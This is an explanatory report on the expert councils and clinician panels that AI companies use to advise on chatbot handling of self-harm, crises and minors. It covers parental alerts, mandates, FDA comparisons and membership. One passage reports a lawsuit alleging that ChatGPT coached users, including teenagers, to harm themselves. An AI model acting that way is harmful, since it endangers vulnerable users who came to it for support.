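# Expert advisory councils at AI companies on mental health, self-harm and minors

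## What these expert councils do and which companies have them

An expert council at an AI company is a small standing group of outside specialists, such as psychologists, physicians and child development researchers, that advises the company on how its chatbot should treat people in crisis, people who talk about harming themselves, and minors. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, introduced an AI Wellbeing Expert Council in April 2026. Both companies and several competitors also use looser arrangements in which clinicians comment on chatbot responses.

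One question such a group faces is when a company should tell a parent that a teenager has discussed self-harm with a chatbot. Meta described its approach in *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (July 2026). An AI system looks for signs of risk in teenagers' conversations with the Meta AI assistant. For now, a person reviews every chat the system flags, and Meta then alerts the parent who supervises the account. A clear reference to self-injury warrants an alert, even if the teenager phrases it subtly. Meta also alerts the parent when the intent is ambiguous, accepting that some parents will receive a distressing message without real cause.

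Engineers cannot work out from the software alone how sensitive to make the detector. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 10,000 teenage users are at real risk, and that the detector catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. About 100 of its 109 flags would then be false. A less sensitive setting would spare most of those 100 families a false alarm but miss more of the ten teenagers at risk. How many false alarms are acceptable for each teenager correctly flagged depends on what frightened parents do next, and on whether teenagers who expect a report home stop talking to anyone. Human reviewers can remove many of the false flags, but they also need a rule for deciding, and setting it involves the same difficulty.

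Not all specialists agree on how parents should be involved. Children and Screens, an American institute concerned with children's digital lives, asked its own council of researchers and clinicians a related question, whether minors should need a parent's permission to use an AI companion, meaning software built for ongoing, personalised conversation. The members voted seven to two in favour of requiring permission. The published comments include a warning that cutting off access often leads to secrecy, and that a young person thinking of coming out may need a private first step. Ellen Wartella of Northwestern University thought 18 was much too old a cut-off and suggested 12 or 13.

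The balance is different again for adults, because they can consent. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a feature that lets an adult nominate one person whom OpenAI may notify if a conversation suggests a serious risk of self-harm. Trained staff review each case, and OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour. The notification gives the general reason but no transcript. Meta is building a way to call the emergency services when a user of any age seems at imminent risk of suicide. This extends a practice that led to over 19,000 referrals from Facebook and Instagram in 2025. Each of these designs requires someone to make a judgement about privacy, consent and clinical risk before engineers can build it.

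### Four arrangements for bringing in experts

A standing expert council keeps the same members from one meeting to the next and can take up policy questions, such as which features to build and for whom. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI promises regular check-ins and recurring meetings, and gives one example of the members' advice. While preparing parental controls, it asked individual members which controls to build first and how to notify parents of a teenager who appears to be in distress. Their comments shaped the tone of the messages. Digital Watch Observatory's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists the council's eight original members; by June 2026, OpenAI's page showed six.

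Meta drew its council largely from three advisory groups it already worked with, on suicide and self-harm, youth, and body image, and added new specialists in responsible AI, according to *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI*. Meta's teams meet the members regularly to present AI features they are building for teenagers and get feedback. The first product Meta credits to this process is a tab where supervising parents can see the topics their teenager has raised with Meta AI in the past seven days.

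A clinician panel is larger, and its members mostly work on the chatbot's answers, which they can do well without being asked whether a feature should exist. In October 2025, OpenAI described its panel, the Global Physician Network, as nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that month, credits more than 170 mental health experts with helping to improve how ChatGPT's default model responds to distress. Meta's panel has more than 75 clinicians who specialise in teenagers' mental health. They reviewed answers to hundreds of prompts about suicide and self-harm, and one lesson Meta drew from them was that its assistant should not shut down such a conversation too abruptly.

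Some companies consult experts through an outside organisation. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has begun working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP). The association is bringing together clinicians, researchers and people who have lived with thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and Anthropic intends to use their guidance in training, product design and evaluation. Anthropic also works with ThroughLine, a company that maintains a verified network of crisis helplines and services across more than 170 countries. ThroughLine mainly supplies the helplines shown in Claude's crisis banner, but Anthropic says it also learned from ThroughLine how to respond to a crisis with empathy.

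OpenAI added an arrangement of this kind in 2026 with the American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for psychologists in the United States. They held a meeting early that year with clinicians, educators and youth representatives. According to OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026), they plan to write guidance for parents and school psychologists and hold more meetings with teenagers and families. An association may be harder for a company to ignore than a single professor because it has its own reputation and members to protect, but it may also become reluctant to risk a prominent partnership.

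Finally, a company can employ clinicians. Google's clinical director for consumer and mental health, Megan Jones Bell, co-wrote the company's April 2026 account of its safeguards with its head of trust and safety. Anthropic relies partly on what it calls in-house experts to decide how Claude should behave in sensitive conversations. Staff clinicians can see drafts and deadlines that outside advisers don't, but their employer sets their pay and can overrule them in private.

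When a company uses several arrangements on one product, their roles are hard to tell apart. In one short passage, OpenAI credits Trusted Contact to the Global Physician Network, the expert council and the APA without saying what each contributed. A reader cannot tell from it whether the council helped set the threshold for a notification, wrote the wording, or saw a late draft. The number of experts listed is therefore a poor guide to how much any of them decided.

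### Who has what

Google has clinical staff but names no outside council. In *An update on our mental health work*, Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) say Google redesigned the crisis panel in its chatbot Gemini with "clinical experts", but they don't say who these experts are, how many there are or whether Google employs them. They also announce $30 million over three years for crisis helplines worldwide, which may help callers a good deal but doesn't give outside specialists a say in how Gemini behaves.

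Microsoft has a large panel of physicians for Copilot Health, which interprets medical records and data from wearable devices and launched for adults only. *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 230 physicians from over 24 countries inform the product, alongside an internal clinical team. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* refers more broadly to hundreds of clinicians and external reviewers for health. Neither account describes a group that advises on suicidal users or minors, and no such council was found at Microsoft.

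We found no expert council at Character.AI either. The company, whose users chat with invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended chat. K-12 Dive quotes its promise to keep collaborating with "safety experts, regulators, and other stakeholders", but the quote doesn't identify any of them. The table below omits xAI, which makes Grok, and Snap, which offers a chatbot in Snapchat. Their omission doesn't mean they lack a council.

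**Expert arrangements at AI companies, as of December 2026**

| Company | Group | Arrangement | Size and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | Expert council | Eight members at the announcement on 14 October 2025; six listed in June 2026 | OpenAI; Digital Watch Observatory |
| OpenAI | Global Physician Network | Clinician panel | Nearly 300 in October 2025; more than 260 in May 2026 | OpenAI for the 2026 figure |
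| OpenAI | American Psychological Association | Convening organisation | Joint work announced 6 August 2026 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Head of mental health and well-being product policy | Specialist on staff | In post by August 2026 | OpenAI |
| Meta | AI Wellbeing Expert Council | Expert council | April 2026; number of members not given | Meta |
| Meta | Suicide and self-harm advisers | Older standing group, first set up for social media | Still active in July 2026 | Meta |
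| Meta | Clinicians specialising in teenagers | Clinician panel | More than 75, July 2026 | Meta |
| Anthropic | International Association for Suicide Prevention | Convening organisation | Begun by the time of an undated post, no earlier than November 2025 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | ThroughLine | Helpline supplier that also advises | Services in more than 170 countries | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | In-house experts | Specialists on staff | Number not given | Anthropic |
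| Google | Clinical director; "clinical experts" | Clinician on staff; unnamed experts | April 2026 | Jones Bell and Richardson |
| Microsoft | Physicians for Copilot Health | Clinician panel for an adult health product; no council on crises or minors found | More than 230, March 2026 | Gross and colleagues |
| Character.AI | "Safety experts" | Unnamed; no council found | October 2025 | K-12 Dive |

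Almost everything in the table comes from the companies' own announcements, and the figures need careful reading. OpenAI reported a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists in October 2025 and "more than 260 licensed physicians" in May 2026. In August 2026 it wrote of working with more than 260 "mental health experts". Not all physicians specialize in mental health, and OpenAI does not explain whether people left, whether it stopped counting the psychologists, or whether the two later figures describe the same people. The company also assembles groups for single projects. In September 2026 it released an open test of chatbot answers, which more than 80 licensed mental health experts had helped to develop (OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026).

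A company that doesn't allow minors can avoid some of the questions that councils advise on. Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be 18 or over and disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors, so it has no teenage accounts on which to send alerts to parents. Its users still include adults in crisis and young people who lie about their age. A critic quoted in Fortune (2025) made a similar point about Character.AI's ban, arguing that it left in place the design features that make people, including adults, emotionally dependent. OpenAI chose to keep teenagers and build for them, which gives its experts more to advise on. Since August 2026, it has automatically placed users it estimates to be under 18 in a separate version of its chatbot, described in its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

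Some specialists doubt that companies ask the right people. In April 2026, six months after OpenAI's council was formed, Jennifer King, a privacy and data policy fellow at Stanford, said in KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* that many people study these harms but "they're often not consulted". Her remark does not show that any particular council is a sham, but a company cannot refute it by listing eminent advisers.

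### The lawsuit and the inquiry before OpenAI's council

OpenAI announced its council after a summer of legal and political pressure. On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued the company in California. According to the Fox Business report *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT parental controls with help of mental health experts*, he had turned to ChatGPT for mental health support, and his parents found the conversations when they searched his phone after his death.

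State and federal officials were also putting pressure on AI companies. The day before the family sued, the National Association of Attorneys General had publicised a letter on child safety from a bipartisan coalition of state attorneys general to the leaders of the AI industry. In September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, partly out of concern for minors. Torney (2025) cited both in written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 September, along with press reports of earlier lawsuits against Character.AI. OpenAI released its parental controls in late September and announced the council about two weeks later.

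In a post published before the council's formal launch, OpenAI wrote that it had begun convening the council "earlier this year". It later added that it had first consulted many of the members informally, but gave no date for those conversations. This sequence is compatible with a plan that was already under way and that outside pressure sped up or made more public. It does not establish that either the lawsuit or the inquiry caused the council, although the headline of Ammon News' *OpenAI forms expert council to bolster safety measures after FTC inquiry* suggests a link to the inquiry.

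Legal pressure has grown since then. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that a court had coordinated a number of mental health cases about ChatGPT into one California proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more. In March, the family of a 36-year-old man who had died in Florida sued Google over his conversations with Gemini; Google said the chatbot had repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026).

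Experts whom KQED consulted thought that, without federal regulation, court rulings were doing the most to make technology companies act. If they are right, a company facing that pressure may convene clinicians to get better advice, to show a judge, regulator or worried parent that it took advice, or both. Outsiders can't tell these motives apart, but they can more easily examine the terms on which the experts work.

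### Authority, independence and transparency

An expert council's authority can range from giving advice the company is free to ignore to being able to stop a release. OpenAI says its council advises on product, research and policy decisions, but that the company "remains accountable for the choices we make". This means OpenAI can't pass blame to its advisers, but it also leaves every decision with OpenAI. Advisers without a veto can still influence a company's rules, at least when the company is willing. In *Working with experts around the world to support our global community*, Meta traces several rules on its social networks to regular consultations with suicide prevention experts from over 20 countries. One of these rules bans graphic images of cutting, even when the person posting them is seeking support. Guadalupe Hayes-Mota, who directs the bioethics programme at Santa Clara University,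 raised the question of authority with KQED, asking who is "actually making the decision when the crisis pops up".

Advisers are independent if they can give unwelcome advice without losing money, access or their seat. Pay alone doesn't determine this, because an unpaid adviser can be swayed by the value of access, and a paid one can be largely independent if her contract protects her. A company's use of the word "independent" is also little evidence either way. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* described that group as "independent" in September 2026, while the announcement of the company's wellbeing council does not use the term, but this may only be a difference in drafting. Independence depends on who appoints the members, who can remove them, and what they may say in public.

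Transparency means how much outsiders can learn about the members, the questions put to them, their advice and the company's reply. OpenAI has published its council members' names and the general topics they discuss. When Meta introduced its council, it gave several institutional affiliations but no names. Children and Screens discloses more about its council's views by issuing short statements, based on votes, that show where its experts agree and disagree. This is easier for an institute that doesn't sell a chatbot or have a lawsuit to defend. Meta's announcement of its alerts to parents quotes one outside supporter, Larry Magid of the online safety group ConnectSafely, on the balance between privacy and safety, but doesn't mention whether any adviser disagreed.

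An arrangement can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, a clinical director may be able to delay a launch but not criticise it publicly, while an outside association can publish whatever it likes but may have no influence on the next model.

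## Setting the mandate: what the council's answer can change

A company that convenes a council has to decide what happens when members object to one of its plans. The council's mandate, the document that sets out its tasks and powers, can give members anything from a briefing to a veto. The table below divides that range into five levels of authority, using a hypothetical case in which the council objects to a company's plan to make its self-harm detector less sensitive so that fewer parents receive false alarms.

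| Level of authority | What the company must do | What happens after the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Told | Inform the experts of a decision it has already made | The change goes ahead, though a comment may influence a later one |
| Asked | Consult the experts before it decides | The company hears the objection and may ignore it without explanation |
| Owed a written reply | Consult them, then answer their advice in writing | The company may go ahead but must give the council its reasons |
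| Able to delay | Hold the change for a fixed period if the council objects | The old setting stays for, say, 30 days while the company gathers evidence or revises the plan |
| Able to block | Obtain the council's consent | The old setting stays until the council agrees |

A council can have different levels of authority over different questions. It might be able to delay a new feature for teenagers but only be told about a change to the wording of a help page. Timing also matters, because asking for advice a week before launch, when engineers have finished the work, is in practice close to just informing the council. A duty to reply in writing forces someone at the company to commit to a reason, which the council can later compare with what happened, even if the duty may look weak beside a veto.

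### Where OpenAI and Meta stand

OpenAI's council is at the "asked" level, and only for the subjects OpenAI chooses to raise. OpenAI says the members' role is to advise, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, and that "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". It doesn't name any decision that must go to the council before launch, and it hasn't committed to answering advice in writing or holding a release. It says it will share what comes out of the work, but it could keep that promise with a summary that left out every disagreement.

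Meta's council falls between "told" and "asked". At the regular meetings, Meta plans to "share updates" and "gather feedback". An update can come after Meta has decided, while feedback on an unfinished feature can still change it. Meta credits the council with "valuable input" on the topics tab for parents, but doesn't say what the input was or whether it changed the tab.

Nothing in the companies' public wording lets either council delay a release, though either company may have granted more power in an unpublished contract or charter. OpenAI's clinician panel may have more effect than its council on what users read, since the panel's members work directly on the chatbot's answers.

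### The advice on parental controls

OpenAI gives only one example of advice it took from the experts. They advised it on which parental controls to build first, how to notify parents, and what tone to use. Because OpenAI consulted them as individuals, there was no collective position for the company to accept or reject.

OpenAI had also settled much of the plan by early September 2025, when it announced that within a month parents would be able to link their account to their teenager's, turn off features such as memory, and receive a notification if the system detected acute distress. It expected the council to help with "future iterations" of these controls. The experts may have helped shape this first list, or they may have seen it once it was nearly complete.

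Advice on the order in which a company releases controls and on the tone of its alerts can still matter a good deal. A control protects nobody until the company releases it, and a badly worded alert could lead a frightened parent to punish a teenager who needs help. But the tone of an alert only matters if the system sends one.

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains how that decision works. A parent invites a teenager to link accounts, and the teenager has to accept. Software then looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm. A small team of specially trained people reviews what it finds and, if they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone alert, unless the parents have opted out. The example of the experts' advice leaves out several questions that this design raises:

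- How strong must the signs be before the software involves a reviewer, and how many false alarms are acceptable? OpenAI says it would rather alert a parent than stay silent, but gives no rate.
- What happens to teenagers who never link an account? OpenAI was still building its age prediction system when the controls launched, so it had no parent to notify for these users.
- What training do the reviewers need, and what should they do if the conversation suggests that the teenager is afraid of the parent?
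- When should the company call the emergency services? At launch OpenAI was still working this out.

Clinicians have at least as much to contribute to these questions as to the tone of a message. OpenAI says it was working with mental health and teen experts on the notifications, so council members may well have discussed some of them. The example does not show that their advice changed any of the answers. OpenAI also says that the advocacy group Common Sense Media and the attorneys general of California and Delaware informed its approach. An attorney general can sue a company, which gives the company a reason to listen that it doesn't have with an adviser.

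### How the FDA uses its advisory committees

Expert bodies that can only make recommendations have a long history in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a medicine in the United States, has about 30 advisory committees of outside experts. The agency might ask a committee whether the evidence supports approving a new drug. The members hear from the manufacturer and the public, discuss the evidence and usually vote. The FDA makes the final decision.

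Rules on openness and conflicts of interest make this advice harder to dismiss than advice given in private. The law requires the meetings to be open to the public, with rare exceptions, and the FDA publishes transcripts. Members must disclose financial interests related to the topic, including those of a spouse or dependent child. If a member has a conflict, the FDA can exclude them or grant a waiver, and it must publish any waiver and the reasons for it at least 15 days before the meeting.

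GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, examined how these rules worked at 17 meetings of the committees that review opioids. The 496 invitations resulted in 15 recusals and one financial waiver. The auditors also found that the FDA had still not published how it judges financial conflicts, more than 13 years after a law required it to issue guidance. The rules also miss some ties. HealthDay's *FDA Patient, Consumer Reps Often Tied To Pharma-Funded Groups* (2026) describes a study of nearly 240 meetings, almost 40 per cent of which included a patient or consumer representative with active links to an advocacy group partly funded by drugmakers.

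The FDA usually acts as its advisory committees recommend. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, reviewed 409 meetings on human drugs between 2010 and 2021. Of the 298 votes they could compare with the agency's actions, 262 matched (88 per cent). For new drugs, the FDA followed positive votes much more often than negative ones. It eventually approved 142 of the 147 drugs with a positive vote (97 per cent), but also 20 of the 60 with a negative one.

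Many of those 20 approvals came years after the vote, when new evidence may have been available, so not all of them are cases of the FDA overruling its advisers. One year after a negative vote, the FDA had declined to approve 88 per cent of the drugs. But it rarely consulted the committee again before approving a drug the members had opposed, so in most cases they could not say whether any new evidence had changed their minds.

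*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019), an earlier study, gives a somewhat different picture. It found that the FDA departed from 22 per cent of recommendations at 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015, and that in three-quarters of those departures the agency was more restrictive than its advisers. Daval and colleagues point out that this study followed each decision for only one year, which leaves out the late approvals. Zhang and colleagues also found that the FDA departed from recommendations more often when the committee was divided. This suggests that a council's advice carries more weight when its members agree, whatever its formal powers.

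The 88 per cent agreement rate has several possible explanations, as Daval and colleagues acknowledge, and the figure alone does not show which is correct. The advisers may have persuaded the agency or correctly predicted what it already intended to do, or the agency may have organised the committee in a way that favoured the answer it wanted.

An agency can also weaken its advisers by not consulting them. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. In 2025 the FDA's head of drug evaluation, George Tidmarsh, called meetings on individual drugs "redundant", according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. Former commissioner Robert Califf disagreed, saying that staff find it extremely useful to know what other experts think before they decide. Analysts at Jefferies counted only seven meetings that year, and the agency went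 against the vote in three, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. No committee then considered a drug application for nine months, until the end of April 2026. BioSpace's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* links the gap partly to turnover in the agency's leadership. Akin's *FDA Seeks To Recruit Scientific Expertise And Consumer Voices To Advisory Committees* (2026) reports that the FDA has since begun looking for new members through public nominations.

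An AI company's council is more exposed to this problem than an FDA committee, because outsiders don't know which questions the company could have asked. A mandate can reduce it by listing decisions that the company must bring to the council. These could include any new feature for users under 18 and any change to the point at which the company alerts a parent or calls emergency services.

### What data and safety monitoring boards see

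A data and safety monitoring board is a small group of specialists that monitors a clinical trial while it is running. In many trials, patients and researchers are blinded, meaning they don't know who is receiving the new treatment, because knowing could bias the results. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*, the board is generally the only group with access to unblinded data on both safety and effectiveness during the trial.

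The board reviews the results at intervals and can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop. The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, sets up the board, but the board works independently of it (Morgan Lewis, *FDA Releases Guidance on Data Monitoring Committees for Clinical Trial Management*, 2024). *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* describes the board's role as "purely advisory". A sponsor would still need some confidence to overrule the board, because the board has seen evidence that the sponsor has not. In the trial described in *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*, the committee running the study learns only whether the board recommends continuing or stopping, not the interim results.

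Some trials also require the sponsor to explain its decision. *The impact of high versus standard enteral protein provision on functional recovery*, the protocol for a trial in intensive care, leaves the final decision with the sponsor. But if the sponsor rejects the board's advice, it must send the advice and its reasons for rejecting it to the ethics committee that reviews the trial. This is close to the "written reply" level of authority, except that a third party also receives the reply.

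Trials can also define a bad result in advance. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery* describes a trial in patients whose bowel cancer has spread to the lining of the abdomen. The protocol calls for the trial to end at its first check, after 80 patients, if fewer than half the patients in the experimental group complete the planned surgery, or if that group's rate of major complications is at least 20 per cent higher than the comparison group's.

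AI companies could borrow all three practices. Before launching alerts to parents, for example, a company and its council could agree on a false-alarm rate that would trigger a review. The council could then see the actual rate every month. If the company rejected the council's advice, it could send its reasons to a committee of its board of directors. The comparison has limits, because a monitoring board judges one treatment against a fixed protocol, while a chatbot may change several times between council meetings. But it suggests that access to data can give advisers influence even when they have no power to decide.

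### How much power to give a council

Companies have good reasons to keep a council advisory. The company remains legally responsible for its product, and a psychologist who attends a few meetings a year may not want to share that responsibility. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, note that the law may limit how much power a company can transfer to such a body. Even if a contract makes a board's decisions binding, the company could still go ahead with a release, and the worst legal consequence would be liability for breach of contract.

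Outside advisers also know less than staff. Schuett and colleagues point out that an external board depends on public information and on whatever the company decides to share, which may be late, selective or hard to find in long documents. A council that vetoed a feature after seeing a short presentation could easily be wrong. Internal teams may also check their work less carefully because they assume the council will catch their mistakes.

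A council that had to approve every change could also delay urgent fixes. If a new version of a chatbot begins giving dangerous answers about self-harm on a Friday evening, engineers should be able to fix it that night rather than leave it in use until the council can meet.

Schuett and colleagues argue that ethics boards with binding powers would probably be more effective than advisory ones, and that creating one would be a more credible commitment to safety. They regard the decision to release a model as one of the most important points at which to intervene. As a compromise, they suggest letting the company's directors override the ethics board if they match its voting majority. In 2023 they knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram. They expected many companies to refuse to create one.

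Advisers without formal power can publish their views or resign, as nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at the police equipment maker Axon did in 2022. Because a member can resign only once and may not be free to publish, these options work poorly for the ordinary disagreements that make up most of a council's work, such as whether an alert should go out after one worrying message or three.

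The arguments for keeping the council advisory are weaker against a power to delay than against a veto. A delay leaves the final decision and the legal responsibility with the company. The council's lack of information is partly a reason to give it more data, and a delay gives it time to ask for some. Urgent repairs need an exemption, but a company that has spent six months building a feature for teenagers can usually wait another 30 days.

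For a council on mental health and minors, a reasonable starting point would therefore be to require the company to reply in writing to all formal advice and to let the council briefly delay planned launches that affect users under 18. If the delayed feature turned out to be protective, teenagers would go without it for a month, so the council should have to vote on any delay and give its reasons in writing. The mandate would also need to specify who decides what counts as an urgent repair, because an engineer might see a more sensitive detector as a safety fix while a psychologist might see it as a threat to teenagers' privacy.

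### Measuring authority by contested decisions

A mandate describes a council's formal authority. To find out how much authority it has in practice, one can look at decisions where its experts' advice differed from what the company already planned.

In an invented example, a company puts 20 questions to its council over a year. The council agrees with the company's plan on 15 and opposes it on five. The company changes one of those five plans and goes ahead with the other four. It could truthfully report that it followed the council's advice in 16 of 20 cases, or 80 per cent, even though it changed only one of the five plans the council opposed, or 20 per cent.

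The second figure is the better measure of authority because the company would have done the same thing without a council in the 15 cases where they agreed. If the company had ignored all five objections, it could still have reported following the advice 75 per cent of the time. It could also raise the first figure by asking easier questions. If the council agreed with 95 plans and opposed five, and the company again changed one, the share of advice it followed would rise to 96 per cent, but the share of contested decisions it changed would still be 20 per cent.

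In general, if the council agrees with *A* plans and opposes *D*, and the company changes *C* of the plans the council opposed, then:

- share of advice followed = (*A* + *C*) / (*A* + *D*)
- share of contested decisions changed = *C* / *D*

The contested share also has weaknesses. With only five cases, one more concession would double it to 40 per cent. It counts a change of tone the same as a change in who receives an alert, so a reader also needs to know what the decisions were. It can understate the council's influence if the company's staff drop a bad idea because they expect members to object, and overstate it if the company changes course because of a lawsuit. A low share is not always a failure, since the council may have been wrong and the share does not measure the quality of its advice.

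Working out the figure requires knowing what the company planned before it asked, which can be hard to establish. In July 2026, an FDA committee voted to let certain pharmacies dispense two peptides, substances that some people inject in the hope of better sleep or more energy. *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides* (Semuels, 2026) reports that the agency's staff had advised against it. However, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had already supported easier access to peptides. If the FDA now allows them, the committee may have changed the agency's position, or it may have given the agency's political leaders the answer they wanted. A company's safety staff may also disagree with the executive who approves a launch, so the record should show what the person with the final say intended beforehand.

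A company that wanted others to be able to check its figure would need to keep:

- its plan, with a date earlier than the first conversation with the council
- the question it put to the members and the evidence it gave them
- their advice, including any minority view
- the final decision, who made it and why
- what the company actually released, since a plan can change again before launch
- a list of relevant decisions that it did not take to the council

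The last item is the easiest to neglect. Without it, a company could get a perfect score by asking the council only about things it was already willing to change.

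## Choosing and paying the members

A council's membership partly determines whether it notices a flaw in a plan. OpenAI chose eight people for its council in October 2025, most of them academics who study how technology affects mental health. By June 2026 it listed six.

**Members of OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI**

| Member | Position | Main subject | Listed in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
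| David Bickham | Research director, Digital Wellness Lab, Boston Children's Hospital | Social media and young people's mental health | Yes |
| Mathilde Cerioli | Chief scientific officer, everyone.AI, a nonprofit | AI and children's cognitive and emotional development | Yes |
| Munmun De Choudhury | Professor of interactive computing, Georgia Tech | Computational study of online technology and mental health | Yes |
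| Tracy Dennis-Tiwary | Professor of psychology, Hunter College; co-founder of Arcade Therapeutics | Digital games for mental health | Yes |
| Sara Johansen | Psychiatrist, Stanford University | Digital mental health | No |
| David Mohr | Professor, Northwestern University | Technology to prevent and treat depression and anxiety | Yes |
| Andrew Przybylski | Professor, University of Oxford | Effects of social media and video games on wellbeing | No |
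| Robert Ross | Former head of The California Endowment, a health foundation; began as a paediatrician | Public health and health philanthropy | Yes |

The group knows a lot about children and digital media, which suits a company that had just released parental controls. Mohr and Dennis-Tiwary work on software meant to improve mental health, so they can tell OpenAI what such tools have and haven't achieved. De Choudhury could help check whether a detector misses signs of distress in how some groups of users write.

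The list includes no specialist in suicide prevention, no teenager, no lawyer who works on privacy or child protection, and nobody whom OpenAI presents as having lived through a suicidal crisis, though a member may have. OpenAI chose the fields before it named anyone. Its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says the company was convening experts in "mental health, youth development, and human-computer interaction". Suicide prevention is part of mental health, but a company can easily recruit several mental health experts without finding one who specialises in it.

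### The missing suicide-prevention specialist

ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* reports that the technology news site Ars Technica found the lack of a suicide prevention expert on the council striking so soon after the Raine family's lawsuit. The article adds that more than forty experts had called a month earlier for involving people with experience in suicide prevention.

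OpenAI's defence is that it has this expertise elsewhere. In its announcement of the council, it describes a smaller group of clinicians within its Global Physician Network, whose fields include psychiatry, paediatrics and crisis intervention. These clinicians test ChatGPT's responses and help shape the model's behaviour and the company's policies. But OpenAI doesn't name them in the announcement or say whether they meet the council, so outsiders can't tell if a suicide specialist was present when the council discussed alerts to parents.

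Specialist knowledge of suicide matters because much of it is surprising. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) summarises the clinical background for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. A person's risk can rise and fall within a single conversation. The strongest predictor is past behaviour, especially earlier attempts and self-harm, and most AI systems have no access to this history. Many people who injure themselves do not want to die, although self-injury is linked to a higher risk of suicide later.

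Even specialists predict suicide poorly. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as estimating that three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. An alert about someone who would not die by suicide isn't necessarily a mistake, since that person may still badly need help. A council that understood this figure might ask which responses help anyone in distress and do little harm to people who were never in danger. It would probably not ask engineers for a detector that picks out the people who will die.

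Specialists also bring specific proposals. The Jed Foundation, an American nonprofit, has worked for more than two decades to prevent suicide among teenagers and young adults. Its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* asks companies to connect people in acute distress directly to crisis services and to send them a caring message 24 to 72 hours later. Similar follow-up measures have reduced suicide attempts in studies. The letter also asks companies to stop offering emotionally responsive chatbots to anyone under 18. A specialist with these views may help a company improve its crisis features but would also oppose part of its business.

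The psychiatrist Allen Frances (2025) doubts that a lack of expertise is the main problem. He argues in Psychiatric Times that a safer chatbot would be less profitable because it would flatter users less and hold their attention for less time. If he is right, adding another specialist would not resolve the conflict between safety and profit, because OpenAI would already know what she was going to recommend. She could still make the company refuse her advice explicitly, which it doesn't have to do if nobody gives it.

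### From eight members to six

By June 2026, OpenAI's page on the council no longer listed Johansen or Przybylski or described the council as having eight members. The page gives no reason or date for the change. The two may have resigned, taken other work or finished an agreed term.

It still carries its original date of 14 October 2025, and OpenAI calls the remaining six "this initial group". A reader who had not seen the earlier list would reasonably conclude that the council started with six members. One dated sentence about the change would have prevented this, even if the two members preferred to keep their reasons private.

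The change also left gaps in the council's expertise. OpenAI says it broadened its search to include psychiatry, but none of the six remaining biographies describes a psychiatrist. Ross is the only physician left, and he has spent much of his career in philanthropy. Przybylski was the only member at a British university. Five of the remaining biographies name American institutions, and Cerioli's doesn't specify a country.

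### Meta's unnamed members

Suicide prevention seems better represented at Meta. Its council includes members of the company's existing group of suicide and self-harm advisers, and Meta lists the National Council for Suicide Prevention among the members' affiliations, along with the University of Michigan, the University of Texas and the University of Southern California. Meta's wording could mean that these are the affiliations of the whole council, or only of the new members who specialise in responsible AI.

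Without the members' names, nobody outside Meta can check what they have published, whether they treat patients or who else pays them. A member affiliated with the University of Michigan could be a leading researcher on adolescent suicide or a computer scientist with no clinical experience. The affiliation also gives the council some of the university's reputation, although the university may have had no part in the appointment.

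A company can have good reasons to withhold a member's name. People who work publicly on child safety or suicide sometimes face harassment, and a member with personal experience of a crisis may not want an employer to know about it. The company can withhold those names and still publish the rest, and it could state each unnamed member's profession, specialism and financial ties.

### Who should choose the members

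OpenAI selected its own council and had informally consulted many of the members before appointing them. A company that works with people first can learn who gives clear and practical advice, but also who tends to agree with the company.

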